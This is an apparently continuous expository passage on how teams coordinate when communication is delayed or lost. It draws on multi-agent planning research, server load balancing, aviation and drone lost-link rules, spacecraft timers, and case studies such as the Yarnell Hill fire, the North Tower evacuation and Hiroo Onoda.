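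Delayed information can also change which action is best for a single agent. Dumnich and Wolfe (2025), in *Wait a Second! How Delays Disrupt Optimal Policies*, prove this with a video game in which a shooter faces a moving target in a row of three locations. One weapon destroys the target, but only if the shooter is in the same location. The other weakens the target wherever it is, by 25 to 75 per cent of full health depending on the distance. When the shooter and a target at full health are both in the middle and the shooter's information is current, the first weapon is best because it ends the game at once. If the information is one step old, there is only a one-in-three chance that the target is still there, and the second weapon is best.

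However, if only some messages are delayed, the precise weapon remains the better choice until the probability of delay reaches 80 per cent. A plan made for instant messages can therefore remain the best one even when delays are likely. In a larger simulated game, Dumnich and Wolfe found that policies learned without delay also did worse once delay was introduced.

### Imaginary play

When contact fails for a longer time, an agent can keep track of its teammates by simulating them. Karabag, Neary and Topcu (2022), in *Planning Not to Talk*, call this *imaginary play*. The team starts with a joint plan, which gives an action for every agent in every combination of positions, sometimes by a random draw. While the link works, the agents share their positions at each step and choose the joint action together. When it fails, each agent does the following on its own:

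1. It takes its teammates' last known positions and actions, and uses a model of how they move to draw a possible new position for each.
2. It combines these imagined positions with its own true position and picks a joint action from the plan.
3. It carries out its own part of that action and assumes that its imaginary teammates carry out theirs.
4. It repeats these steps until contact returns, then replaces the imagined positions with the real ones.

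Teammates who lose contact can use the joint plan to estimate what the others are doing, much as a navigator using dead reckoning estimates position from speed and heading. This fails when the estimate is wrong in a way that changes what they should do. For example, if two robots must take turns in a narrow valley, each may assume that the other is waiting, and both may enter.

How often this happens depends on how closely the plan ties the agents' movements together. Karabag and colleagues measure this with *total correlation*,

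C = H(X₁) + H(X₂) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ),

where Xᵢ is the whole path of agent i, including its actions, and H is *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable something is. The sum treats the agents' paths as unrelated, and the last term is the unpredictability of all the paths taken together. If the paths really are independent, C is zero.

For example, suppose two robots must use different valleys, and they toss one coin to decide who takes which. Each robot's route has an entropy of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), and so does the pair of routes, because one route determines the other. C is therefore 0.69 + 0.69 − 0.69 = 0.69. If instead the first robot always takes the upper valley and the second always takes the lower one, all three entropies are 0, so C is 0. Both plans keep the robots apart while the link works. If the link fails before the toss, the second plan still works,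 but robots using the first must each toss their own coin, and they end up in the same valley half the time.

Karabag and colleagues proved that if a plan succeeds with probability v when the link works, its probability of success under imaginary play is at least

v − √(1 − e^(−C)).

This holds even if the loss of contact depends on what the agents have done, as when a robot drives behind a mountain. In the coin example, the bound is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29, and the true value is 0.5. If contact instead drops out at random in a fraction q of the steps, qC replaces C. When dropouts are rare and the task is short, a second bound, based on the probability that contact never drops, can be better.

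The planning method balances success against dependence by maximising the probability of success with a working link, minus a small penalty for long routes and a larger one for an upper estimate of total correlation. It finds only a local optimum.

In a simulated test of the method, two robots had to reach their targets through a lower valley or an upper one. The lower valley was the shorter route for both, but they had to take turns to avoid a collision. The upper valley passed a lake, and each robot had a 5 per cent chance of slipping at every move. A standard plan, made assuming the communication link would always work, sent both robots through the lower valley, while the low-dependence plan sent one through each.

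| | Standard plan | Low-dependence plan |
|---|---|---|
| Total correlation | 13.8 | 2.4 |
| Success with full contact | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Success with no contact | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The low-dependence plan's success rate is two percentage points lower than the standard plan's when the link works and fifteen points higher when it doesn't. If every outage lasts a whole mission, the standard plan is better overall as long as the link is down on fewer than about 12 per cent of missions. When interruptions were brief, the standard plan's success rate fell noticeably only if contact was missing on more than 40 per cent of steps.

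The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. For the low-dependence plan, which has a total correlation of 2.44, the formula guarantees a success probability of only about 0.01 when there is no contact, but the plan achieved 0.97. The formula guarantees nothing for the standard plan. Total correlation counts every link between the agents' paths, including harmless ones, so it seems more useful for comparing plans than for predicting how often one will fail.

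The experiment was also small, and its conditions were favourable. The robots knew their own positions exactly, had a correct model of how they moved, and could interfere with each other only by coming too close. Above all, imaginary play assumes that teammates are still following the plan. If a robot learns where the target is and changes course without permission, its partner's simulation will be wrong even if the model of movement is perfect.

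### When everyone acts on the same old report

Imaginary play fails when agents' beliefs about one another are wrong. A team can also perform badly because its members all believe the same thing. Mitzenmacher's *How Useful is Old Information?* gives the example of a supermarket that announces a newly opened checkout. Shoppers hurry to it, and it soon has the longest queue.

He studied this *herd behaviour* in a model of a computer system with many servers. Tasks arrive at random, and each joins the queue at one server. A notice board shows the length of every queue, but the system updates it only periodically. Joining the shortest queue works very well when the board is always current. On a busy system, even slightly old information makes this strategy worse than choosing a server at random, because all the tasks that arrive between two updates go to the few servers that had the shortest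 queues at the last update, while the others run out of work.

Suppose 100 servers each finish about one task a minute, and 90 new tasks arrive every minute. The board shows ten idle servers and won't change for five minutes. In that time 450 tasks will arrive, and each server can finish about five.

| How each task chooses | Tasks sent to each "idle" server in five minutes |
|---|---|
| One server at random | 4.5 |
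| The less busy of two random servers | 8.6 |
| The least busy of three random servers | 12.3 |
| The least busy server on the board | 45 |

Mitzenmacher's remedy, in the second row of the table, is to send each task to whichever of two randomly chosen servers the board shows as less busy. The idle servers still get more work than the rest, but not ten times as much. In simulations with 100 servers and with eight, this did better than the other methods in the table over a wide range of update intervals. Comparing three servers was usually worse than comparing two, because it sends more tasks to the same servers. When the information is very old, choosing a single server at random works best, because the board is then almost useless for judging how busy the servers are now.

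Pasquale (1988) proposed in *Intelligent Decentralized Control in Large Distributed Computer Systems* that agents with outdated and differing views of a system should randomise their decisions to avoid conflicts, because this needs very little communication.

Herding also depends on whether everyone's information is equally old. When Mitzenmacher randomly varied the age of each task's report but kept the average age the same, all the methods that used the reports did much better. Choices for tasks that arrived together differed because they were based on different reports, a few of them nearly current. A dispatcher who sends every team the same bulletin at the same moment loses this advantage.

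If the tasks can write on the board, a better remedy is for each new task to add itself to the count for the server it has chosen. The board then shows the next task that the queue has grown, even though it doesn't yet show which tasks have finished. In Mitzenmacher's simulations with 100 servers, this worked better than choosing between two random servers when updates were far apart. The designers of TranSend, a real system, used essentially this method to stop rapid swings in its queues. But it requires a shared record that everyone can reach, which a team with a broken link doesn't have.

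Teammates can choose at random without any contact, but this suits only tasks where they do best by spreading out. The two robots that must lift a target together need to go to the same place, and if each tossed a coin, they would end up in different places half the time.

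## What should a team agree before contact is lost?

Two robots that must lift a target together can rely on meeting only if they choose the place while they can still communicate. A *default plan* is what all members have agreed to do if they hear nothing. It lets each member predict where the others are and what they will do next, which can be more useful than new information that only one member has.

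When an aircraft loses its radio in cloud, air traffic controllers depend on a plan agreed in advance, because the pilot can't see other aircraft and the controller can't tell the pilot where they are.

### The rule for a lost radio

A pilot flying on instruments follows a *clearance*, a controller's permission to fly a certain route at a certain altitude as far as a named point, the *clearance limit*. The controller often gives the rest of the clearance later and meanwhile tells the pilot what to expect. Section 91.185 of the US aviation regulations, which eCFR's *IFR operations* gives in full, covers pilots who can no longer exchange messages. A pilot in clear weather must stay in it and land as soon as practicable. A pilot in cloud must do the following:

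1. *Route.* Fly the route in the last clearance. If the controller was steering the aircraft by headings, fly straight to the point or route that the controller named when giving them. Without an assigned route, fly the one the controller said to expect or, failing that, the one in the flight plan.
2. *Altitude.* On each segment of the route, fly at the highest of three altitudes: the last one assigned, the one the controller said to expect, and the minimum for instrument flight on that segment.
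3. *Time to leave the clearance limit.* If an approach to the airport begins there, start down as close as possible to the time at which the controller said to expect further clearance. If the controller gave no such time, use the estimated time of arrival. If no approach begins there, leave at the expected-clearance time, or on arrival if there is none. Then fly to a point where an approach does begin, and start down as close as possible to the estimated time of arrival.

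Suppose a flight takes off at 14:00 with a planned flying time of 90 minutes, so its estimated arrival is 15:30. The controller has assigned 7,000 feet and told the pilot to expect 9,000 feet ten minutes after departure. The clearance limit is a holding point short of the airport, and the pilot should expect further clearance at 15:10. The radio fails at 14:20, while the plane is in cloud.

| Time | What the pilot does | Reason |
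|---|---|---|
| 14:20 | Stays on the assigned route and climbs to 9,000 feet | The minimum here is 4,000, so the expected altitude is the highest of the three |
| 14:35 | Crosses mountains at 12,000 feet | The minimum here is 12,000 |
| 14:50 | Returns to 9,000 feet | The minimum is now 5,000 |
| 15:00 | Reaches the clearance limit and circles | The expected-clearance time is 15:10 |
| 15:10 | Leaves for the point where the approach begins | No approach begins at the clearance limit |
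| 15:20 | Arrives and circles again | The estimated arrival time is 15:30 |
| 15:30 | Starts down | |

The controller can draw up the same table without hearing from the pilot, because every entry comes from the clearance, the flight plan, the chart or the clock. She keeps other aircraft away from 12,000 feet over the mountains. At 15:05 she can let another aircraft cross the holding point at 11,000 feet. She can also let one land at 15:15, because the silent aircraft won't start descending until 15:30. The pilot could have landed sooner, but an early descent would have surprised the controller. A note in the FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2014) describes this kind of control as "based on anticipated pilot actions".

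If the controller has no radar, she also needs to know when to stop waiting. The FAA's *Section 4. Control Actions* tells controllers to restrict or suspend any traffic that the missing aircraft could affect for 30 minutes after a relevant time, such as its latest estimated arrival time at the airport. On this flight, the restriction would last until 16:00. Normal traffic then resumes if the other pilots or operators agree, and their agreement must hold for another 30 minutes.

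The pilot can also set the aircraft's transponder to code 7600, which signals a radio failure to controllers with suitable equipment. If the pilot can still hear, the controller can ask questions and have the pilot answer by turning the aircraft or changing the transponder setting.

The rule leaves some room for judgement. In the FAA's manual for pilots, *Section 4. Two-way Radio Communications Failure* acknowledges that it is "virtually impossible" to provide for every situation and reminds pilots that they may break the rules as far as an emergency requires. A pilot who does so may avoid a danger the rule didn't foresee, but the controller's table no longer applies.

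### When the two sides have different defaults

A default plan helps only if everyone has the same one. When an aircraft loses its radio in the European Union, the crew normally keeps the last assigned speed and level for 20 minutes after setting code 7600. In the United Kingdom the period is 7 minutes, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Radio Communication Failure Procedures* (2025). A crew that mistakenly applies the EU rule in the United Kingdom could stay at its old level for 13 minutes longer than the controller expects, covering almost 100 nautical miles at 450 knots.

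The British regulator told controllers to watch for this mistake, although it judged its existing guidance enough to prevent any added risk. The EU has also introduced a separate code, 7601, for crews who stay in clear weather, but this code doesn't make the aircraft's label flash on British displays. The regulator expects new international rules to take effect in November 2028.

The waiting period is needed because the two sides may notice the failure at different times. The *Communication Failure Policy Review* (2025) from IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers, explains that a controller responsible for a large area may not try to call an aircraft for many minutes. If the crew changed altitude at once, it would depart from its clearance before the controller knew anything was wrong.

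### Hold, continue, return or decide on the spot

Section 91.185 requires a pilot in cloud who loses radio contact to continue with the plan. A team could instead agree that a member who loses contact will stay put, go back or decide independently what to do. Each choice suits different conditions.

| Default | What it assumes about change | How reversible a mistake is |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | The holding place stays safe for as long as fuel or supplies last | Easy to undo at first, impossible once they run out |
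| Continue | The world changes slowly or predictably over the length of the plan | Often hard to undo, because each step uses fuel and closes off other options |
| Return | The way back and the starting point have stayed safe | Usually cheap, since the member can try the task again later |
| Decide on the spot | The world changes faster than the plan allows for, and the person there can see how | Acceptable if one member's mistake doesn't ruin what the others are doing |

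A drone's operator has to decide before take-off what the aircraft will do if the control link fails. The pilot on the ground can no longer steer it then, so it follows a stored procedure. The FAA's *5-2-9 Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016) required this procedure to include at least a route, points to circle, altitudes, arrangements for communication, and places to end the flight deliberately if the operator couldn't recover the aircraft. Many drones signal the failure with a dedicated transponder code, 7400.

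Holding gives the link time to recover. In the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) in Controlled Airspace Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC)* (2019), an advisory committee recommended that charts mark special holding points for drones. It also recommended setting, for each phase of flight, how long a drone should wait after losing its link before it acts. This wait could be much longer at cruising altitude than near an airport. The holding points worked well in test flights, but only a few aircraft took part. Early walkthroughs suggested problems near airports when several drones needed to hold at once, which could easily happen because one fault can cut many links.

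Small drones often return instead. A draft operator's manual by Lamprecht, in *Link Loss (LTE)*, describes an aircraft that flies home automatically when it loses its link. The manual warns that it may injure people or damage property on the way because no pilot is in control. Such an aircraft could hit a crane that went up after take-off.

Spacecraft usually have to continue, since they can't park or go home. Many carry a *command-loss timer*, an on-board clock that restarts whenever a command arrives. If the timer runs out, the spacecraft treats the silence as a fault in its own equipment and may switch to a spare receiver or start a stored program. A short timer risks a needless switch when controllers have nothing to send. The *Voyager 30 Year Plan*, for the two Voyager probes launched in 1977, provides an on-board sequence that would continue the mission if a probe could no longer receive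 commands. Such a sequence can stay useful for years because the motions of the Earth and the probe are predictable.

Engineers can also use a spacecraft's default behaviour to find its signal. In October 2024, a command to turn on a heater triggered Voyager 1's automatic fault protection, and two days later the ground antennas couldn't detect the probe's signal. According to NASA, the engineers correctly worked out that the probe had lowered its data rate to save power, which had also changed its signal, so they knew what to look for.

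Armies face faster and less predictable changes, so they often leave more to the person on the spot. The *commander's intent* is a short statement of what an operation is for and what it should achieve. Suppose a driver is told to take supplies over a bridge, but finds the bridge down and the radio dead. If the driver knows that a village needs the supplies by nightfall, he or she can look for a ford instead of waiting at the river. The U.S. Army's 2012 doctrine calls this "disciplined initiative within the commander's intent". The reason, according to The Lightning Press' *ADRP 6-0 Mission Command (2012)*, is that no one person knows enough to make every important decision, and subordinates often understand a battle better than their commander does.

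When the driver has discretion, others can predict the driver's purpose but not where the driver will be. A second truck that was due to meet the first at the bridge won't know which ford to try. Subordinates must also believe that they really have discretion. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Townsend admits that many soldiers find the idea "confusing or insincere", because practice can differ from doctrine.

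### The locker-room agreement

Robot soccer needs both discretion and coordination. The players have to react within moments, and their messages may not arrive. In *Robustness to Lost Messages*, the computer scientist Peter Stone (1998; not the Stone of the Air France search) describes players that never need a message to act. Each player maintains its own picture of the game and uses messages only to improve it. It also keeps playing while it waits for a reply, since otherwise one silent teammate could leave it waiting forever.

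Stone and his colleague Manuela Veloso combined this with what they called a *locker-room agreement*. Before the match, when the players can communicate freely, they agree on formations, the roles within each formation, and moves for situations such as a corner kick. They also agree on *triggers*, the conditions for changing formation. For example, a team that is losing late in the match might switch to a more attacking one. Every player can follow the score and the clock, so they can all switch at the same time without sending a message.

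The agreement fixes the roles but not which player fills each one. If a defender runs forward with the ball, a midfielder can take over in defence. The two may briefly disagree about who is defending, because neither has to wait for the other's confirmation. Soccer players can usually correct that mistake by running back, but a disagreement over which of two aircraft should descend would be much more serious.

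### When the default plan is out of date

The main objection to default plans is that a team bases them on what it knew before losing contact, so they can be wrong by the time anyone uses them.

The controllers' federation notes that the basic principles of the international radio-failure rules have not changed since 1948, although aircraft now fly much further. A crew that loses radio contact in cloud may have to continue for hours to its original destination, crossing borders without contact and perhaps entering airspace near a conflict. Some countries have sent military aircraft to intercept airliners that lost contact. For drones, *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures* requires that a lost-link procedure be predictable, but also that the aircraft land safely if the weather changes unexpectedly. A fixed route is predictable, but it does not meet the safety requirement if it takes the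 drone through a new thunderstorm.

An outdated plan can still keep teammates out of one another's way. If an aircraft loses contact and its destination has closed, a controller who knows its planned route can still clear a path for it, but the aircraft needs somewhere else to land. Teams can reduce the danger of following an outdated plan by adding expiry times, triggers for changing course or rendezvous points, though each has drawbacks.

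An *expiry time* limits how long members follow the plan. Suppose two rescue teams plan to cross the causeway in the earlier example, where crossing is again worth 10 if it is open and −30 if it is closed. If they can't check it and returning to camp is worth 2, crossing is better only while the probability that it is open exceeds 0.8. That probability falls to 0.8 five minutes after a report of "open", so they should agree to cross only if the last such report is no more than four minutes old. If the report is five minutes old, they will turn back even though the causeway would be open four times out of five.

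The teams' watches must also agree. If they differ by two minutes, then for two minutes around the cut-off one team will cross while the other turns back. A safety margin like the one between leases wouldn't help, because an earlier cut-off would only make those two minutes come earlier.

With a trigger, a team changes its plan when a particular event occurs instead of at a set time. Suppose two teams must meet at a bridge or a ford. Meeting at the bridge is worth 10 if it is open, meeting at the ford is worth 6 because the route is longer, and any other outcome is worth 0. They agree to use the ford if a marker post shows that the bridge has flooded. Each team notices a flood with probability 0.9 and, when there is no flood, wrongly thinks there is one with probability 0.05. The teams' errors are independent.

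When the bridge is flooded, both teams go to the ford 81 per cent of the time and end up in different places 18 per cent of the time. When the bridge is open, false alarms separate them 9.5 per cent of the time. The trigger is worth having only if the probability of a flood is between about 16 and 73 per cent. Below that range, the teams do better by always going to the bridge, and above it by always going to the ford. If both teams could read the marker perfectly, they would never separate, and the trigger would always be at least as good as either fixed plan. The score and the clock are good triggers in soccer because all the players can read them accurately.

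A *rendezvous point* is an agreed place or time for getting back in contact. On 21 July 2023, a series of commands accidentally turned Voyager 2's antenna 2 degrees away from Earth, cutting off contact. NASA JPL's *NASA Mission Update Voyager 2 Communications Pause* explains that the probe automatically resets its orientation several times a year to keep the antenna pointing at Earth. The next reset was due on 15 October, 86 days after the mistake.

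NASA's engineers didn't want to wait for Voyager 2's October reset, so they tried sending a command despite the probe's misdirected antenna, with the reset as their fallback. The command worked, and the probe's response arrived after two weeks, as reported in Connecticut Public's *After a 12.3-billion-mile 'shout,' NASA regains full contact with Voyager 2* (2023).

A team on the ground also spends time getting to its meetings. If two search parties return to a junction every two hours and each return takes 20 minutes, they lose a sixth of their searching time. When one party learns something at a random moment, the other hears about it an hour later on average. Meeting every hour would halve that delay but take up a third of their searching time.

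The controllers' federation reports that ICAO is also considering letting crews choose from a short list of defaults: returning to the departure airport if the radio fails soon after take-off, diverting to an alternative airport named in the flight plan, or continuing. Until the controller knows the crew's choice, she will probably have to keep other aircraft well away from all the possible routes, which delays those flights. The crew could announce its choice with transponder codes 7601 to 7604, but ordinary flights already use these codes and existing equipment doesn't treat them as emergencies. The federation instead recommends having the aircraft keep to its clearance for a minimum time and using other channels, such as satellite calls.

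A drone's pilot may also be able to telephone the controller, and the 2019 committee recommended listing a phone number in the flight plan for this purpose. But while the control link is down, neither can change the drone's route, even if both know it leads into a storm.

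## Why do people keep acting on an outdated picture?

Even after a team agrees on a default plan, its members can act on an outdated picture because they don't realise it is outdated. This happened at a wildfire in Arizona, in the evacuation of the World Trade Center, and to a Japanese soldier who fought on for more than 28 years after his war had ended. In all three cases, some messages got through, but people misread, discounted or disbelieved them.

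### The Yarnell Hill fire

On 30 June 2013, a wildfire near Yarnell, Arizona, killed 19 members of the Granite Mountain Hotshots, a crew that fought wildfires on foot. Others at the fire thought the crew was on safe ground about a mile away. The fullest account is the Arizona State Forestry Division's *Yarnell Hill Fire Serious Accident Investigation Report* (2013).

For most of the day, the crew worked on a ridge beside ground that had already burned, which firefighters call "the black". It is usually safe because little is left to burn. That afternoon, a thunderstorm sent a front of strong wind towards the fire.

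| Time | What happened | What others knew or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 15:26 | The weather service warns of winds of 40 to 50 miles an hour from the north-northeast | Fire managers pass the warning on by radio, and Granite Mountain confirms it |
| About 15:50 | The wind shifts and drives the fire towards Yarnell | Granite Mountain's superintendent tells an operations chief that he is working his way off the top of the ridge |
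| About 15:55 | The crew reports that it is in the black | Its lookout, who has just left his post, believes it is there and watching the fire |
| About 16:00 | The crew of a supervising aircraft asks whether to call a "time out" | An operations chief replies that Granite Mountain is safe |
| After 16:04 | The crew leaves the black and heads for a ranch | Nobody else realises that it has left |
| About 16:20 | The crew descends into a canyon and loses sight of the fire | Others still place it in the black |
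| 16:30 | The storm's wind reaches the southern edge of the fire and turns it south | |
| 16:39 | The crew calls for help | The aircraft's crew takes the broken message for another unit's request |
| About 16:42 | The fire overruns the crew | |

Several people had heard that the Granite Mountain crew was moving. Its superintendent said over the radio that the crew was going to its escape route. The leader of the Blue Ridge crew asked whether they were in the black, meaning ground that had already burned. The superintendent answered that they were picking their way through it, and mentioned a road and a ranch. The Blue Ridge leader assumed he meant a ranch to the northeast, across the black. He checked which road it was, and the superintendent agreed with his description. Each man thought the other had understood, but Granite Mountain then went southeast through unburned brush to a different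 ranch.

The people listening had one clue that something was wrong, because, as the investigators pointed out, a crew in a safety zone doesn't need an escape route. The aircraft's crew noticed the movement and asked if everything was okay, and the superintendent said they were just moving. Asking which safety zone he meant might have exposed the mistake. But his crew was experienced and had reported being in the safest place on the fire, while every other ground crew had been working in unburned brush. The managers were also busy evacuating a town.

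The Granite Mountain crew's information was also going out of date. From the ridge, they had seen the fire moving parallel to them or away from them. From the canyon, they could see only some of the smoke, which lags behind the fire. After the storm's wind arrived, the fire moved at 10 to 12 miles an hour, or a mile every five or six minutes.

The crew had received the wind warning, which was about 50 minutes old when they started down. The investigators suggested two possible reasons why they went anyway. An earlier warning of strong winds that afternoon had proved false, so the crew may have expected another false alarm. Or they may have thought the wind shift at 15:50 was the predicted change. Nobody who was in the canyon survived to confirm either explanation.

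The outdated picture also slowed the search. A helicopter started searching over the crew's last reported position, where backpack pumps left by earlier firefighters looked like the crew's equipment. It found the crew nearly an hour after taking off.

The investigators chose not to identify causes in the sense of errors or violations. They found no sign of negligence and judged the managers' decisions reasonable. A second investigation for the state's workplace safety agency, Wildland Fire Associates' *Granite Mountain IHC Entrapment and Burnover Investigation* (2013), did name contributing factors. These included the extreme fire and the Forestry Division's failure to properly reassess its risks and tactics once the fire had escaped the first attempts to stop it. A state safety commission then fined the division $559,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arizona agency fined $559,000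 in Yarnell Hill firefighter deaths* (2013). The division contested the citations, and the two sides settled in 2015 (Arizona Division of Occupational Safety and Health, 2015).

The two investigations also differ over the radio messages. The first attributed the confusion to brief and vague radio traffic in general. The second, by Wildland Fire Associates, says the crew erred by not telling its supervisor where it was going and by what route. Its own timeline has the superintendent telling an operations chief that the crew was moving off the top, and another chief overheard that it was using its planned route to "the structures". So the crew announced that it was moving but never made its destination clear. The second investigation also had less information, because the US Forest Service refused to let its employees be interviewed.

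### The evacuation orders in the North Tower

On 11 September 2001, the South Tower of the World Trade Center collapsed at 9:59 and the North Tower 29 minutes later. Smith (2005) reported that at least 121 firefighters died in the second collapse.

The crew of a fire department boat on the Hudson River reported the first collapse immediately. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, found no evidence that anyone at the site received the message, because firefighters had abandoned every command post nearby. Anyone who did hear it might still have been unsure what had happened, since on the tape that Smith quotes, the crew reports that a building has "partially collapsed" and part of the rest is unintelligible.

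Within a minute of the South Tower's collapse, a chief leaving the North Tower's lobby ordered everyone out of the building, though he didn't know the South Tower had fallen. Firefighters upstairs had heard a roar and lost the main lights, but only those near a south-facing window could see why. From what they could see and hear, many of the others reasonably guessed that a bomb had gone off or that the top of their own tower had partly collapsed.

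The 9/11 Commission gave four reasons why some firefighters didn't receive the order. Radios worked poorly in such a tall building, and too many people were using the main channel. Some firefighters were off duty and had no radio. Others had been sent to the South Tower and were probably listening to its channel.

The building had a repeater, which relays radio signals between the lobby and the upper floors. According to American RadioWorks' *The Response on the Ground*, it was working that day, but a chief thought it was broken, so the commanders in the North Tower didn't use it. The Commission could not establish whether it kept working after the South Tower fell.

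Missed messages explain only some of the deaths. At most 32 of the fire companies sent to the North Tower were inside it, and at least 24 of those received the evacuation order, by radio or in person, so no more than a quarter missed it. Many firefighters who received the order still died, because they stopped to help civilians, tried to gather their units or didn't hurry. The Commission concluded that the radio failures contributed to the deaths but were not their primary cause.

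Most of the orders for firefighters to leave didn't mention that the South Tower had fallen. The chiefs also didn't use the department's procedure for an imminent collapse, which requires them to keep repeating "Mayday". Several survivors believed they and others would have left faster if they had known the other tower had fallen.

Police teams in the North Tower did get the reason with their order. The team on the 31st floor found the news so hard to believe that it asked for the message to be repeated, then left. This suggests that the reason helped, but the police also had stronger radios and far fewer people on their channel, and all of them were on the right channel. The comparison can't separate these effects. Survival also doesn't measure how well the message worked, because members of another police team got out and then died while searching nearby for civilians.

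Some of the people who stayed knew that the South Tower had collapsed. One fire officer accepted the risk, and his unit delayed its own escape to help people who couldn't walk. A senior chief misjudged the risk, arguing that the North Tower would stand because the aircraft hadn't hit it on a corner. A better radio wouldn't have changed either decision.

### Hiroo Onoda

Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer, went to the Philippine island of Lubang in December 1944 to wage guerrilla war. In his memoir, *No Surrender: My Thirty-Year War* (1974), he says he was ordered never to give up, with no end date, and promised that his superiors would come back for him however long it took.

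In the autumn of 1945, Onoda and three companions first found a leaflet announcing that the war had ended, but they rejected it as a trick. This was defensible at the time, since armed men were still hunting them and an enemy still at war might well have dropped such a leaflet. Later search parties left newspapers, family letters and photographs, and called to him through loudspeakers, but Onoda judged these to be forgeries or impersonations. Over the years one companion surrendered and two died in gunfights, while the group's raids killed and injured islanders.

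In February 1974 a young Japanese traveller, Norio Suzuki, found Onoda and told him the war was over. Onoda replied that he would stop only on orders from a superior. Suzuki went back to Japan, and in March Onoda's former commander, Major Taniguchi, came to Lubang and read him an order to stop fighting. Onoda then surrendered.

Repeating the news did little to persuade Onoda, because he could explain every message as an enemy trick. Suppose he thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the war was over and, if it was still on, an even chance that the enemy was running a campaign of false messages. Suppose also that he was certain to receive messages if the war was over. One leaflet then raises the probability of peace from 10 to 18 per cent. Ten more leave it at 18 per cent, because a false campaign would include them too. Someone who treated ten leaflets as ten independent reports would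 be 99 per cent sure of peace. The team that overlooked a dead link made the same mistake when it counted each missed heartbeat as separate evidence.

Onoda needed a message that the enemy would find hard to fake. If a deceiver had one chance in a thousand of producing Onoda's commander in person, that visit would raise the probability that the war was over from 18 per cent to more than 99.

This arithmetic justifies Onoda's first refusal better than his later ones. He also had evidence that didn't come from the search parties, above all that no Japanese force returned in almost three decades. The longer none came, the less likely it was that the war was still going on. His account of his reasoning is also less reliable because he gave it after he knew the truth and had reason to present his choices as sensible.

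### Experiments with late reports

The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer studied delay in the laboratory with a simulated forest fire, which, unlike a real disaster, can be rerun with faster messages. Each participant, as fire chief, watched the fire on a computer map, sent out fire-fighting units, and relied on the units' reports to learn where they were and what they were doing. In *Dynamic Decision Making: The Effects of Task Complexity and Feedback Delay* (1991), Brehmer and Allard made some of these reports arrive late.

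Late reports made the participants much worse at controlling the fire, and practice didn't help them compensate. They could have let the units make more decisions for themselves, since a unit at the fire has current information when its chief doesn't, but participants with late reports did this no more than the others.

The experimenters controlled the delay, so their results show much more clearly than the real fires that the delay caused the damage. However, each participant worked alone at a computer, and their reports were late but not lost. The results therefore don't show how a team would respond if a member went silent.

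Space agencies have studied how communication delay affects working teams because a message takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars. Kintz, Chou and colleagues (2016) had three astronauts on the International Space Station and 18 people on the ground do some tasks normally and others with a delay of 50 seconds each way. After the delayed tasks, participants reported significantly poorer communication and lower crew well-being, and more stress and frustration. In interviews, the astronauts said they had the most trouble with tasks that required a lot of talking with the ground.

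This study used a real crew and real mission controllers, but only three astronauts took part, and most of the measures were the participants' own ratings. Everyone also knew about the delay, unlike the people at Yarnell Hill, who didn't know their information was old. The study therefore measures how unpleasant and awkward a known delay is.

### Which explanations hold up?

Brehmer's experiments support the claim that people don't allow enough for delays in the reports they receive. The evidence for the other common explanations comes mainly from the cases, whose investigators knew the outcome before they began. That knowledge can lead to *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were. The Arizona State Forestry Division investigators explicitly tried to avoid this bias.

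Wildland Fire Associates criticised the fire's managers for carrying on with their plan at midday, when the fire had made their tactics unlikely to succeed. The first investigation team suspected that the Granite Mountain crew had the opposite tendency, a "bias for action", and left a safe place because staying there felt useless. Both explanations could be true, since they concern different people. But if investigators can explain the same deaths by too much persistence and by too little, neither explanation would have been much help in predicting them.

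People may also *fail to notice that reports have stopped*, which fits the facts at Yarnell Hill more closely. The investigators couldn't verify any message from the crew between 16:04 and 16:37, and nobody raised an alarm in that time. The crew had no agreed time to call in, so its silence never counted as a missed report. Radio traffic was also heavy, which made one quiet crew easy to overlook. It's unclear whether anyone would have noticed the silence on a calmer day.

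Another possible cause, that people *assumed others had heard*, is harder to show. By 8:57 a.m. on 11 September 2001, the fire department had ordered the evacuation of both World Trade Center towers, but nobody told the operators answering emergency calls. For the next hour, the operators often told callers not to leave on their own. The 9/11 Commission documented the failure, but it may have happened because someone thought the operators already knew, or because nobody thought of them.

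*Distrusting corrections* has better support, because some of the people involved described their own reasons. Onoda did so at length. In the North Tower, a police officer thought some firefighters wouldn't take orders from the police, and one firefighter confirmed he had been unwilling to accept an evacuation order from them that morning. Another firefighter said police officers had run past without telling him to leave, so distrust can't explain every case.

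### Read-back, time stamps and check-ins

In a *read-back*, the receiver repeats a message so that the sender can correct it. Barenfanger and colleagues (2004) tested this in hospital laboratories, where staff who telephoned results asked the listener to repeat them. The read-backs exposed errors in 29 of 822 calls, or 3.5 per cent. This is good evidence that read-back catches misheard names and numbers, because each error was found during the call, when the caller could correct it.

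At 9:37, a man on the 106th floor of the South Tower made an emergency call to report that a floor somewhere in the 90s was collapsing. Fifteen minutes later, a dispatcher told police officers that the 106th floor was crumbling. Reading the message back to the caller would probably have caught the error.

Read-back is less useful when two people use the same words for different things. The Blue Ridge leader checked which road Granite Mountain meant, and he got a clear "yes". Naming the ranch or giving map coordinates would have tested whether the two men had the same place in mind.

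A time stamp would have shown the police officers that the report from the South Tower was 15 minutes old. At Yarnell Hill, the crew needed to know when the wind would arrive as well as when the weather warning was issued. The storm front moved at about 16 miles an hour, reaching the northern end of the fire at 16:18 and the southern end twelve minutes later. A message giving its position and speed would have shown that the wind shift at 15:50 was not the front arriving. Investigators worked out these times afterwards, so it is uncertain whether anyone could have sent that message on the day. The argument for time stamps is persuasive, but neither case tests it.

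*Scheduled check-ins* establish when a silence begins, as the reporting times behind aviation's alert phases do. Wildland Fire Associates note that some fire managers require supervisors to call by a set time and confirm that they have lookouts, communications, escape routes and safety zones. The managers at Yarnell Hill had no such rule. If the crew had been required to call every 15 minutes, at least two calls would have been due between 16:04 and 16:39, when it first called for help.

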